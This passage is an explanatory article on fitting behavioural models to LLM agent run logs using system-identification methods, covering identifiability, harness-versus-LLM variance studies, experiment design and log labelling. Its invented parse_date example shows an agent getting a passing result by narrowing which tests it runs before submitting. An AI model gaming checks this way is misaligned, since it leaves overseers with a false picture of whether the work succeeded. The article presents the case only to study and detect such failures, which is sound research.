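# Applying system identification to LLM agents: building behavioural models from run logs and testing whether they predict failures

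## What system identification is and how it applies to LLM agents

System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds mathematical models of systems from records of their inputs and outputs. An engineer who has to regulate a furnace or steer a ship seldom knows the physics in full, so the engineer records the inputs (fuel flow, rudder angle) and outputs (temperature, heading), fits an equation to them, and tests it on measurements not used in the fitting. *Perspectives on System Identification* (Ljung, 2008) credits Lotfi Zadeh with coining the name in 1956.

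An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, calling a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading the result. Each attempt at a task can leave a log of these steps. System identification, applied to agents, treats the agent as the unknown system and the logs as the measurements. The modeller uses the logs to fit a behavioural model, which is an explicit description of what the agent is likely to do next or how an attempt is likely to end. The modeller then tests whether the model predicts failures in attempts that were not used to fit it.

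Few studies of agents use the term "system identification". Most comparable work is called automata learning (fitting state machines to sequences of actions), process mining (reconstructing a workflow from event records), behavioural profiling or failure prediction. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), for instance, treats recovering an agent's behaviour from its logs as an inverse problem, which a control engineer would recognise as system identification. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) uses the term "agent identification" for a different task, working out which LLM produced a given browsing session, which is closer to fingerprinting. Research in which LLM agents perform system identification on physical systems is a separate subject. Examples are Piga and Forgione's *ASIA* (2026), which uses water tanks and a small drone, and *ASPIRE* (2026), which uses measured data.

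### The classical procedure

The data come first: a list of inputs u(t) and outputs y(t) at successive times t. Next the modeller picks a model structure, a family of candidate models that share a form and differ in the values of some parameters, written θ. Ljung (2013), in *System Identification Overview*, describes a model by the prediction it makes:

ŷ(t|θ) = g(t, θ, Z(t−1))

Z(t−1) stands for everything measured up to the previous moment, and g is the rule that turns it into a forecast of the next output. Fitting means choosing the θ that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

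V(θ) = Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t|θ))²

The difference inside the brackets, between what happened and what the model predicted, is the residual.

A small V is weak evidence that a model is good, because a flexible enough model family will fit the noise in any record. Ljung estimates that when a model with d parameters is fitted to N data points, its mean squared error on fresh data is about (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times its error on the original data. With 10 parameters and 1,000 points, the error is about 2% higher on fresh data. With 50 parameters and 100 points, it is three times as high. The formula assumes that the system and its operating conditions have not changed since the original data were collected.

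This is why the procedure has a validation step, in which the modeller compares predictions with data kept out of the fitting. If the residuals are large or show a pattern, the modeller returns to an earlier step, perhaps to try a different family of models or run a new experiment. The outcome is usually a compromise, and Ljung advises modellers to "not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations". A richer family can come closer to the real system but is also more likely to fit noise, and only more data reduces that risk.

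The kind of model depends on how much the modeller knows about the system beforehand. A white-box model is derived entirely from known physics. A black-box model is a flexible formula that predicts outputs from past inputs and outputs and makes no claim about the mechanism. In a grey-box model, the modeller sets part of the structure from knowledge of the system and estimates the rest from data.

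Ljung uses an electric heater warming a tank of water to show how little physical knowledge it takes to improve a model. An engineer first tries to fit a linear model from the voltage to the temperature, which fails because heating depends on power, and power is proportional to the square of the voltage. The same linear model works once the engineer uses the squared voltage as the input. Ljung says this sort of modelling should need only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

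### A two-parameter example

Take a system whose next output depends on its last output and its last input:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1)

To find the unknown numbers a and b, the engineer pushes the system once and then leaves it alone, so the inputs at times 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0, 0. The outputs at times 0 to 3 are 0, 2, 1, 0.5. At time 1 the equation becomes 2 = a·0 + b·1, so b = 2. At time 2 it becomes 1 = a·2 + b·0, so a = 0.5. The fit did not use the output at time 3, so that reading can serve as a very small validation set. The fitted model predicts 0.5·1 + 2·0 = 0.5, which matches the measured value, so the residual is zero.

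Real readings contain noise. If the last output had been 0.6, no values of a and b would satisfy all three equations. Fitting all three by least squares would give b = 2 and a = 0.52, with residuals of −0.04 at time 2 and 0.08 at time 3.

Now suppose the engineer has only a record of routine operation, in which the input has stayed at 1 for a long time and the output has settled at 4. Every reading gives the same equation, 4 = 4a + b. The true values a = 0.5 and b = 2 satisfy it, but so do a = 0.75 and b = 1, or a = 0 and b = 4. More readings like these would not help, because they would only repeat the equation. The difference matters if someone switches the input off, because the next output would be 2 with the first pair, 3 with the second and 0 with the third.

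The parameters a and b are not identifiable from the settled record because it lacks excitation, which is enough variation in the inputs to show how the system responds. Parameters are identifiable when the available data can single out one model among those under consideration. Identifiability therefore depends on the data as well as the family of models, and the same two parameters were identifiable from the single push.

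*A zero-one law for one-shot system identification*, by Boullé, Halikias and colleagues (2026), covers models that, like this one, add up prescribed terms with unknown coefficients. They prove that a single experiment recovers the coefficients if and only if the terms, evaluated on the data, are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In the settled record y(t−1) is always four times u(t−1), so the condition fails. They also prove that either no input determines the coefficients uniquely or almost every input does. But the inputs in routine operation are not chosen at random, so they may be among the exceptions. Ljung observes that engineers in industry mostly have to work with records of normal production, long stretches of which are useless because nothing happened. Agent logs can have the same defect. Ten thousand attempts at similar tasks, with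 one prompt and tools that always worked, contain almost no information about what the agent does when a tool breaks.

### Inputs, outputs and states in an agent

*AgentTrace* (2026) defines a tool-using agent by four parts: the underlying LLM, the system instructions, the tools, and an orchestration mechanism, the code that parses the LLM's output, checks its format and retries after errors. The harness is everything around the LLM, including any memory the agent keeps. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first prompt to final result, and a run log is the record of it (papers also call it a trace or a trajectory). *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) converts logs from 21 public benchmarks to a single format to compare them. Each log becomes a stream of events, with a header that holds the task and the outcome. An event is a system prompt, a message, a piece of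 the LLM's reasoning, a tool call or an observation, which is what the agent reads back.

With those pieces the control terms translate as follows.

| Control term | Two-parameter example | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | whatever turns u into y | the LLM together with its harness |
| Input | u(t) | the task, the user's messages, the results of tool calls |
| Output | y(t) | the agent's messages and tool calls; over a whole run, success or failure |
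| State | the last output, y(t−1) | all the text the LLM has received or written so far, plus stored memory |
| Disturbance | noise in the readings | randomness in the LLM's sampling, faults and changes that the log does not record |
| Residual | measured output minus predicted output | mismatch between the predicted and the actual next step, or the predicted and the actual outcome |

The state of a system is the information about its past needed to predict its future, given the inputs to come. In the example, one number is enough. A disturbance is an influence that the modeller neither sets nor measures, so whether an influence counts as an input or a disturbance depends on what the log contains. A tool's error message is an input because the agent reads it and the modeller can see it, while the network fault that caused the message is a disturbance.

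The table also places the LLM and the harness together inside the system boundary, but the boundary can be drawn elsewhere. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) draws it around the LLM alone. In its model, the state is the entire sequence of tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes), the input is a token added from outside, and the output is the most recent few tokens. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) also models the LLM as a closed block with inputs and outputs, and takes the system prompt as the control input. *Known By Their Actions* labels the agent's clicks and keystrokes u, the letter control engineers normally keep for inputs. They are inputs if the web page is treated as the system.

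This choice determines what a fitted model describes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* finds a stable behavioural pattern attributable to the underlying LLM after removing the effects of task and harness. *Automata from Agent Traces* finds that the overall structure of behaviour depends more on tools, tasks and prompts than on the LLM. On one benchmark, a single state machine perfectly fitted the logs of four different LLMs. These results are compatible because the first concerns features that the researchers selected for distinguishing LLMs, while the second concerns which steps can follow which. But a modeller predicting the effect of a harness change cannot assume that the same LLM will behave the same way.

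The white-, grey- and black-box labels also apply to models of LLM agents. Nobody can derive an LLM's choices from first principles, so nobody can build a white-box model of a whole agent. But the harness's developers can read its code. If the code allows three retries after a badly formatted tool call and then ends the run, the modeller can build in that rule and fit only the LLM's part, which makes a grey-box model. A classifier that estimates the probability of failure from a log, without modelling the steps in between, is a black-box model.

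### Where the analogy breaks

An agent's outputs are text and actions, so a modeller can't calculate a residual by subtracting "run the tests" from "edit the file". Some researchers convert text into vectors of numbers, which can be subtracted, but a more general solution is to use probabilities. When the noise is Gaussian, the parameters with the smallest sum of squared residuals also make the observed data most probable, which is why Ljung calls the sum of squares a log-likelihood function. A modeller can fit a model of actions in the same way, by choosing the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. For example, a model might predict that after an edit the agent has a 70% chance of testing, a 20% chance of editing again and a 10% chance of searching. The surprise, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is 0.36 if the agent tests and 2.30 if it searches.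 The sum of the surprises over a run replaces the sum of squared residuals. Subtraction still works for a forecast of the outcome, so a run with a predicted failure risk of 0.2 that does fail has a residual of 0.8.

The state is a harder problem. Bhargava and colleagues list three ways in which an LLM differs from the systems of classical control theory. Its state consists of discrete tokens rather than continuous quantities, and it grows with every token instead of keeping a fixed size. Also, only the LLM or somebody outside can write to the state at any one time, whereas in a classical system the input and the internal dynamics act together. The growth causes the most trouble when fitting a model, because if the state is the whole context, practically no state occurs twice and there is nothing to count or average. The modeller has to compress the state, for instance to the label of the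 last step. Agents make this easier because they have a limited set of tools; *Automata from Agent Traces* works with between 6 and 42 distinct labels. The compression still loses information. Two runs can show the same sequence of search, edit and test even though the agent found the right file in only one of them.

Feedback can also make a system's parameters impossible to identify. An agent operates in a closed loop with its environment, because its next input is mostly the result of its own last action. In the two-parameter system, suppose an operator always sets the input to −k times the current output. The equation becomes y(t) = (a − b·k)·y(t−1), so only the combination a − b·k can be estimated from the record. With k = 0.1, the pair a = 0.5, b = 2 and the pair a = 0.4, b = 1 both give 0.3, and no amount of data from that loop separates them. Similarly, if a coding agent edits in such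 small steps that its tests always pass, its logs contain no evidence of how it handles a failing test. Somebody has to break the loop, for example by planting a fault in a tool or by sending the agent inputs chosen as probes.

Control engineers have not fully solved this for their own systems. Ljung lists identifying a nonlinear system in a loop with an unknown regulator as an open problem. Ben Recht (2026), in *Small World Models*, a lecture essay on how detailed a model must be, points out that two systems can behave quite differently when left alone but identically under feedback. Two systems can also behave alike in open loop and differently once a controller acts on them, though Recht doubts that this is common in practice. He advises modellers to cover the signals and disturbances they expect to meet in the world, and to remember that the model will operate inside a loop. For agents,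 this advice matters most when developers act on a model's predictions, for example by stopping runs that seem likely to fail, because that adds a new regulator to the loop.

Finally, the classical procedure assumes that the system in use is still the one that produced the validation data. This is a safer assumption for a furnace, which may stay in service for decades, than for an agent, because vendors replace the underlying LLM every few months. Developers also change the rest of the agent, and the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that changes to prompts, tools or execution logic can each alter behaviour.

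### What an explicit model adds to a success rate

The usual measure of an agent is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks. It tests its work before submitting in 60 of the runs, and 8 of those fail. It skips the test in the other 40, and 22 of those fail. Based on the success rate alone, every run has the same 30% risk of failure. A model that also accounts for testing predicts a 13% risk for runs with a test and 55% for runs without one, and it can do so at the moment of submission, before anyone has graded the result. If the next hundred runs show no such gap, the modeller learns that the model was wrong. A success rate is much harder to refute in this way because it doesn't predict which runs will fail.

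A model that predicts failures well can still be a poor guide to fixing them. For example, we can't conclude from the invented numbers that forcing the agent to test would prevent the 22 failures. The agent may skip the test on harder tasks, which it would have failed anyway.

Developers have practical reasons to want more than a failure rate. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a research system in which a lead agent handed out searches to subagents. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the developers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added step-by-step logging to the live system. Logging was apparently enough to find the cause, so the case supports keeping run logs more than it supports fitting models to them.

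Lopez-Miguel (2026) argues in *ATLAS* for modelling agents' behaviour, on the grounds that success rates and raw logs both give little insight into an agent's strategy. As a proof of concept, he fitted finite-state models to the logs of a penetration-testing agent, which attacks computers to find their weaknesses. The models revealed strategies that are hard to see in the logs. This suggests that models can make one kind of agent easier to understand, but only tests on held-out runs can show whether they also predict failures.

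### Many models for one behaviour

The idea of using system identification to get to know an agent appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, in Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020). Armstrong, who credits the idea to Rebecca Gorman, had human beings in mind more than language models, but the argument covers any agent. He separates three things one might know. Black-box knowledge is the full map from an agent's inputs to its outputs. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the map. Structured white-box knowledge adds what the parts of the algorithm mean, with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". (Control engineers apply black and white to models; Armstrong applies them to what an observer knows or has access to.)

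Armstrong's central point is that behaviour does not determine mechanism. Many different algorithms produce the same outputs from the same inputs, if only because one can always add internal steps that have no effect. The equation 4 = 4a + b also had many solutions, but better excitation could resolve that ambiguity. Here, even a complete record of how the agent responds to every possible input would leave many candidate mechanisms. In system identification, according to Armstrong, the modeller handles this by choosing whichever candidate works for the model's purpose. A linear regression is good enough for many rough jobs but not for calibrating a particle detector.

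Armstrong thinks a preference for simple explanations works well for choosing an algorithm that fits the behaviour, but fails for choosing the labels. The simplest labelling tends to be degenerate, with nearly the whole agent assigned to one module and the others reduced to conduits, so the observer has to supply further assumptions. One commenter doubted that the labels have to refer to anything in the agent. "Preferences" might be a quantity that onlookers compute from the agent's parameters and that its own algorithm never uses.

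This worry applies to behavioural models of LLM agents. When a modeller names one state of a fitted model "verifying" and another "stuck", those names are the modeller's interpretation. The logs support a claim about which steps tend to follow which, and perhaps about how often runs that enter the "stuck" state end badly. That may be enough to predict failures, even if the model has the wrong mechanism inside. Someone who wants to fix the agent, or to know what it would do with different tools, needs more than a match to past behaviour and should probably choose a different model and collect different runs.

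## Choosing what to model, collecting runs and encoding the logs

Before fitting a model, the modeller has to decide what it will describe, which runs to learn from and how to turn each run into data. Mistakes in these choices are hard to spot later, because a fitting procedure will produce a model from almost any data.

### The LLM, the harness or the pair

The choice of boundary matters most if an agent's results change when someone swaps the harness and keeps the LLM. The cleanest way to find out is a grid, in which every LLM runs in every harness on the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the score of LLM m in harness h on repeat r into parts:

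y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

Here μ is the average over the whole grid, α is the LLM's average minus μ, and β is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γ is what remains of a pair's average after subtracting μ, α and β, and ε is the result of one repeat minus its pair's average.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a grid small enough to check by hand. It has three LLMs with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard, three harnesses, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. Each pair attempted each task twice. These are the percentages solved, with the averages added:

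| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The minimal harness never retries a failed tool call or compresses the context. The improved harness does both, and the full harness also checks each step and can roll back to an earlier state. From the averages alone, GLM-5.1 in the full harness should solve about 63% of tasks. It solved 65.5%, so its interaction term γ is a little over 2 points. Squaring the parts and summing them over the nine cells assigns 88% of the variation to the harness, 3% to the LLM and 9% to the interaction. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the LLM.

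Zhang and colleagues explain this using control theory. The LLM receives only the part of the agent's state that the harness puts into its context. It keeps nothing between steps unless the harness feeds it back, and it can correct an error only if the harness reports it. The harness is therefore the controller, and a benchmark score measures the LLM and harness together. They limit the claim to long tasks and LLMs of similar ability.

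One objection is that better LLMs will need less help from a harness. Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as LLMs have improved, but this doesn't show that the choice of harness matters as much as before. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the objection in *Harness-Bench*, where they ran ten LLMs in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. LLMs with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Still, no harness was best for all ten LLMs.

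The number 7.8 also depends heavily on the design of the grid, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it is universal. They chose nearly equal LLMs and harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate. By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight LLMs, from small cheap ones to the strongest then available, each in two working harnesses on 54 benchmarks. The spread between LLMs was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

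Dropping a few LLMs from a grid can change how much the choice of LLM appears to matter relative to the harness. Wang and colleagues ran five LLMs in five harnesses on medical tasks. On questions about long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the LLM, but the ratio rose to 1.45 when they kept only three of the LLMs. In the table of scores that Yao and colleagues published, the main effect of the LLM accounts for 4.7 times as much variation as that of the harness with all ten LLMs, but only 1.1 times as much without the two weakest. Like the settled record in the two-parameter example, an attribution study cannot show the influence of something that hardly varied.

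Other results vary just as widely. On Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes, changing the harness shifts scores by 27.4 points and changing the LLM shifts them by 29.4. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the harnesses' average effects lie between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the LLMs' averages span 27.2 points.

*How good is your harness?* uses a statistical method to estimate how much of the variation in agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, comes from their LLMs and how much from their harnesses. It finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best LLM, and that some harnesses suit some LLMs better than others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of the same benchmark's leaderboard, also finds large gaps between harnesses but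 concludes that the harness alone does not explain the scores.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give an explicit formula for the separation, borrowed from the theory of exam scoring:

P(success) = σ(LLM ability + harness ability − task difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If an LLM has ability 1, its harness has ability 0.5 and the task has difficulty 1, the abilities minus the difficulty equal 0.5, and the predicted success rate is 62%. With a harness of ability −0.5, it falls to 38%. Although the formula has no interaction term, it beat a baseline that gives every agent the task's average success rate when Ge and colleagues tested it on new pairings of LLMs and harnesses that had appeared separately in the data, including on Terminal-Bench 2.0. However, the two abilities can be estimated separately only if the runs mix LLMs and harnesses. If an LLM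 has run only in its maker's harness, and that harness has run no other LLM, only the sum of their abilities is identifiable.

A performance gap between harnesses may also depend on something outside both the harness and the LLM. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that moving OpenAI's LLMs from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy on a corrected Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so a modeller should record time limits as inputs. The size of a gap also depends on which output is modelled. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, compared three harnesses with the same LLM and found pass rates within 8 points of each other, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

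The best argument for modelling the LLM alone is that the resulting model can be reused, because one LLM may run in hundreds of harnesses, none of which its developer controls. Some failures also seem to occur with the same LLM whatever the harness. Shi and colleagues sorted 6,028 failed runs by cause and found that wrong facts, faulty algorithms and edits that broke hidden tests dominated for three leading LLMs in every harness. But modelling the LLM alone requires the full text of every request it received, after the harness had trimmed and summarised it. Ordinary run logs often leave this out. Wang and colleagues captured it by placing a proxy between the harness and the LLM.

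For predicting the failures of an agent in service, modelling the LLM and harness as a pair is safer than modelling the LLM alone. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that with the LLM Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness trailed two others by 8 to 9 points. Each harness caps the length of a single response, and OpenCode does not let the LLM continue after reaching the cap. This ended 34 trials, 33 of which failed. Claude Code reached its cap in 52 trials but prompted the LLM to continue, and one of those trials failed. A grey-box model could include OpenCode's rule directly. OpenCode came out ahead with a different LLM, so numbers fitted to one pair may not hold for another.

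### Existing logs and planned experiments

Existing logs cost little, and if they come from real use, they show how often each situation arises. Benchmark logs are also plentiful. The evaluation by Shi and colleagues produced about 300,000 runs and cost more than $300,000 in computing. But existing logs often lack excitation, meaning that the inputs don't vary enough to identify how the agent responds to them.

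Wang and colleagues had this problem with summarisation, the mechanism that shortens an agent's history when its context fills up. In the harnesses as shipped, it operated in only 2 to 5% of runs, so those logs held little evidence of its effect and might have made it look unimportant. They therefore built their own harness with a smaller input limit, so that the context would fill up, and ran it with summarisation on and off. Without summarisation, one LLM overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate on those tasks fell by 39 percentage points.

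Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue for this approach in general. They want researchers to study AI agents as behavioural scientists study animals and people, by perturbing them and observing what they do. Most agents offer at least four inputs to vary:

| Input | A deliberate change | What the runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Give the agent tasks from another family but keep its tools | Whether its habits depend on the kind of work |
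| Tool errors | Make a search time out, or return a damaged result | Whether it retries, changes tools or makes up an answer |
| Missing information | Remove a file or a detail that the task requires | Whether it asks, looks elsewhere or guesses |
| Prompt wording | Rephrase the instructions without changing their meaning | Whether its path depends on the phrasing |

Varying one input at a time takes fewer runs but misses the effects of combinations. An agent may cope with a broken search tool when the prompt names the right file but fail when it doesn't, and the modeller has to vary both inputs together to detect this. Four inputs with two settings each give 16 combinations, which require 3,200 runs for 20 tasks with 10 repeats of each. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* uses a design of this kind, built on the simulated environment ALFWorld, that lets researchers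 set the tool descriptions, task type and harness independently.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in successful runs, either by injecting a fault at a chosen step or by editing the log afterwards, and kept the cases in which the fault made the task fail. This gave them 303 failed runs with known causes, which are ideal for testing diagnostic tools. But a model meant to predict failures must also be trained on runs in which the agent recovered, or it will learn that every fault makes the task fail.

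Planned experiments also don't measure how common a fault is in real use, so that figure has to come from live logs. Suppose an experiment shows that an agent fails in 60% of runs with a timeout and 10% of runs without one. If the logs show that timeouts occur in 2% of live runs, the overall failure rate should be about 11%.

Repeated runs are necessary because an agent may behave differently when nothing has changed, and a single run cannot show how common a behaviour is. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, gave a team of agents the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, 290 times. The manager agent was supposed to delegate the arithmetic, but in most runs it called the calculation tools itself. In some runs the calculator agent used a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum has none.

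Fournier and colleagues give two formulas for the number of runs. To estimate how often the agent takes a branch with probability p, to within a margin E at 95% confidence, the modeller needs

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / E²

If the agent takes a branch 30% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes 323 runs, and estimating it to within 10 points takes 81. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare branch at least once, the number of runs n must satisfy (1 − p)^n < 0.05, where p is the branch's probability. That means 59 runs for a branch that occurs 5% of the time and 299 for one that occurs 1% of the time, so even 290 repeats of one sum are slightly too few for the 1% branch. Only runs that reach the situation where the branch can occur count, so a branch that opens after a failed test needs that many failed tests.

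Control theory gives some guidance on when designing the inputs is worth the effort. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies a linear system with a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. It compares how much data is needed to identify the true model using random inputs and using the best possible inputs of the same average power.

In one of their examples, the input sets one quantity, which is multiplied by a coefficient to give a second quantity one step later. The two candidate models differ only in whether that coefficient is 0.1 or 0.2. An input of size u makes their predictions differ by 0.1·u whenever it arrives, so only the total power matters and careful design gains nothing. They then add d further inputs that drive parts of the system the engineer already understands. Random excitation now spreads its power over d + 1 inputs,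 only one of which is informative. With nine extra inputs, the informative one gets a tenth of the power, and the engineer may need up to ten times as much data as with a designed input. In general, it is enough to excite the parts of the system that are still uncertain.

Little of the mathematics applies to agents. Nobody has a list of candidate models that is sure to contain the true one, and text has no signal power to hold constant, so it isn't clear what random input to compare against. More importantly, a linear system's response to a small push predicts its response to a large one, but an agent's response to a timeout may not predict what it does with a search result that looks normal but is wrong. The zero-one law from the previous section, by which almost any input works if one does, depends on a similar structure, so it guarantees nothing about agents. However, an experimenter can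 restart many agents from the same saved state, which is seldom possible with a furnace.

The idea of concentrating runs where plausible models disagree does seem to carry over. If one model predicts that the agent will retry after a timeout and another predicts that it will give up, ten runs with a planted timeout are more useful for choosing between them than a thousand routine runs.

### Turning messages into activities

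A run log is mostly text, but many fitting methods need a sequence of symbols. The usual solution is to give each step a label, called an activity. The labelling rules can be very simple. Fournier and colleagues recorded which agent called which tool and when, and used the tool's name as the activity. It is important to settle the rules in advance and apply them to every run.

The hard part is deciding how much detail to keep. In the invented log below, an agent has to fix a bug in the function parse_date in utils/dates.py.

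| Step | What the log records | Coarse label | Fine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for parse_date, finds it in utils/dates.py and legacy/dates.py | search | search, 2 matches |
| 2 | Opens legacy/dates.py | read | read legacy/dates.py |
| 3 | Changes line 14 | edit | edit legacy/dates.py, line 14 |
| 4 | Runs all tests, gets a ValueError | test | test all, ValueError |
| 5 | Changes line 15 | edit | edit legacy/dates.py, line 15 |
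| 6 | Runs all tests, gets a TypeError | test | test all, TypeError |
| 7 | Changes line 22 | edit | edit legacy/dates.py, line 22 |
| 8 | Runs only the legacy tests, which pass | test | test legacy only, pass |
| 9 | Submits | submit | submit |

The agent edits and tests three times without looking at the code again, and it finally gets a pass by running fewer tests. The coarse labels show the loop, because edit and test alternate three times. They don't show that the last test was narrowed, so the run looks the same as one in which the third edit fixed the bug. The fine labels do record the narrowed test, but all nine are different, so a model that treats labels as unrelated symbols will not detect the loop.

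Fine labels also require much more data. Five activities give 25 possible pairs of consecutive steps. Combining six activities with 50 files and three kinds of result gives 900 labels and 810,000 possible pairs, most of which will never occur in the logs.

A better compromise is often to describe each step relative to earlier ones. Labels such as "edit the same file again" and "pass fewer tests than before" make both problems visible in the log and work in any repository. Another option is to record several levels of detail. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) organises the logs of multi-agent systems into activities, actions and operations, which helped developers in a user study find and understand failures. However, it is designed for human readers, and someone would still have to choose a level to fit a model.

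### Rules, LLM labels and structured abstractions

Rule-based labels are easy to produce, repeatable, and open to checking by anyone. They work best when each tool has one purpose. If the agent's only tool is a command line, the rules have to parse the commands, and they will fail on a short script that searches, edits and tests in one go. The labels also don't show why the agent took a step.

An LLM can read the agent's explanations and label the purpose of a step, but its labels contain more error. Shi and colleagues had two people label 200 failed runs with 12 kinds of failure. Agreement between the two people, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66, and an LLM judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.51. Labelling the cause of a whole failure is probably harder than labelling a single step, but even careful people disagreed. A vendor's update to the labelling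 LLM can also change the labels while the agent stays the same, so modellers should fix the LLM's version and recheck a sample by hand.

Bi and colleagues' system, AgentScope, adds structure to the raw log before the run is judged. It first turns the run into a graph with one node per step. Each node records the agent's role, the step's content, purpose and context, the agent's reasoning and action, and signals such as confidence or an intention to stop. Edges show which steps depend on which.

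The system then checks the graph against what Bi and colleagues call neural invariants, which are conditions that should always hold and that include a question for an LLM to answer. To check for "action mismatch", for example, an LLM decides whether an action's tool and arguments fit the purpose of the reasoning step before it. The system checks for ten such failure types, including step loops, premature termination and missed context. Finally, an LLM picks the violation that best explains the bad outcome.

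On the 303 runs with planted faults, AgentScope with GPT-4o found the exact faulty step in 30% of cases. The same LLM found it in 9% of cases when asked to judge the log step by step, and in 2% when shown the whole log at once. AgentScope named the right type of failure in 44% of cases, against 21% for a plain LLM judge. But Bi and colleagues planted the faults according to the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which probably favours it. On 58 runs of hand-built agent systems from another dataset, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found 22% of the faulty steps and the step-by-step judge found 24%. That dataset generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the decisive one.

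The extra structure is also slow to produce. A 4-step run took about 25 seconds to analyse, and a 120-step run took about 750 seconds. The check for loops was the slowest, at around 85 seconds, because it compares segments of the run in pairs. A rule that counts repeated activities would find simple loops almost instantly. It therefore makes sense to start with rules and use an LLM only for fields that rules can't supply, such as the purpose of a step. AgentScope's final verdicts are better suited to explaining failures after the fact, since 30% accuracy is low for training data.

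### Common errors

Many comparisons between agents are misleading because the agents did different tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If the first agent's logs are 80% easy tasks and the second's are 20%, their overall success rates will be 80% and 50%. In a model fitted to the pooled logs, any habit that differs between the two agents may appear to explain the gap. Running every agent on the same tasks, as in a grid, prevents this. With existing logs, the modeller can compare runs of the same task or include task difficulty in the model, as Ge and colleagues do.

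Some runs recorded as agent failures are caused by defects in the task or its environment. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points. Shi and colleagues judged about a third of the hardest tasks they reviewed to be broken and rejected them. In four of these, the simulation never produced the events that the grader required, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. Repairing Terminal-Bench hardly changed the ranking of agents, so such defects may do little harm to a leaderboard. They do more harm to a behavioural model, because it is fitted to individual runs and will associate good behaviour with failure. Tasks that no agent has ever solved should therefore be checked by hand, and the log should record why each run ended.

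Information about the outcome can also leak into the features, the quantities from which a model makes its predictions. The total number of steps and a grader's message at the end of the log both leak it, because neither is available while the run is still going. In the parse_date log, the label "edited the wrong file" would predict failure very well, but assigning it requires seeing the correct solution. AgentScope's choice of a decisive error also leaks information because it uses the whole run. To predict at step 10 whether a run will fail, the modeller should compute every feature from the first ten steps, using rules that don't depend on the result.

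The last common error is to run each task too few times. In *InfoOrgBench*, three identical runs of the whole benchmark gave average scores within 0.4 points of each other, but the score on a single task differed by 5.9 points on average between two runs. Stable averages can hide a lot of variation in the results on individual tasks, which a behavioural model has to predict.

Official submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 include five attempts per task. Five attempts have a 94% chance of including both a success and a failure if the agent fails the task half the time, but only a 41% chance if it fails one time in ten. Without both outcomes, the modeller can't compare successful and failed runs of the same task. In the evaluation by Shi and colleagues, the average score was above 0.9 on 22% of tasks and below 0.1 on another 15%, so more than a third of the tasks would seldom allow a useful comparison.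 It is better to use a few trial runs to find the tasks on which the agent sometimes fails, then run most of the repeats on those. Failures will then be more common in the sample than in ordinary use, so the modeller must reweight the runs before quoting a failure rate.

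## Fitting linear dynamical models to an agent's text

Labels such as "edit" and "test" discard most of what an agent writes. The alternative closest to classical system identification is to turn the text into vectors, fit a linear rule for how the vectors change, and compute residuals by subtracting the predicted vectors from the actual ones. Researchers have tried this on LLMs' answers and on debates between LLMs, but apparently not on agents that use tools.

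### From text to a linear rule

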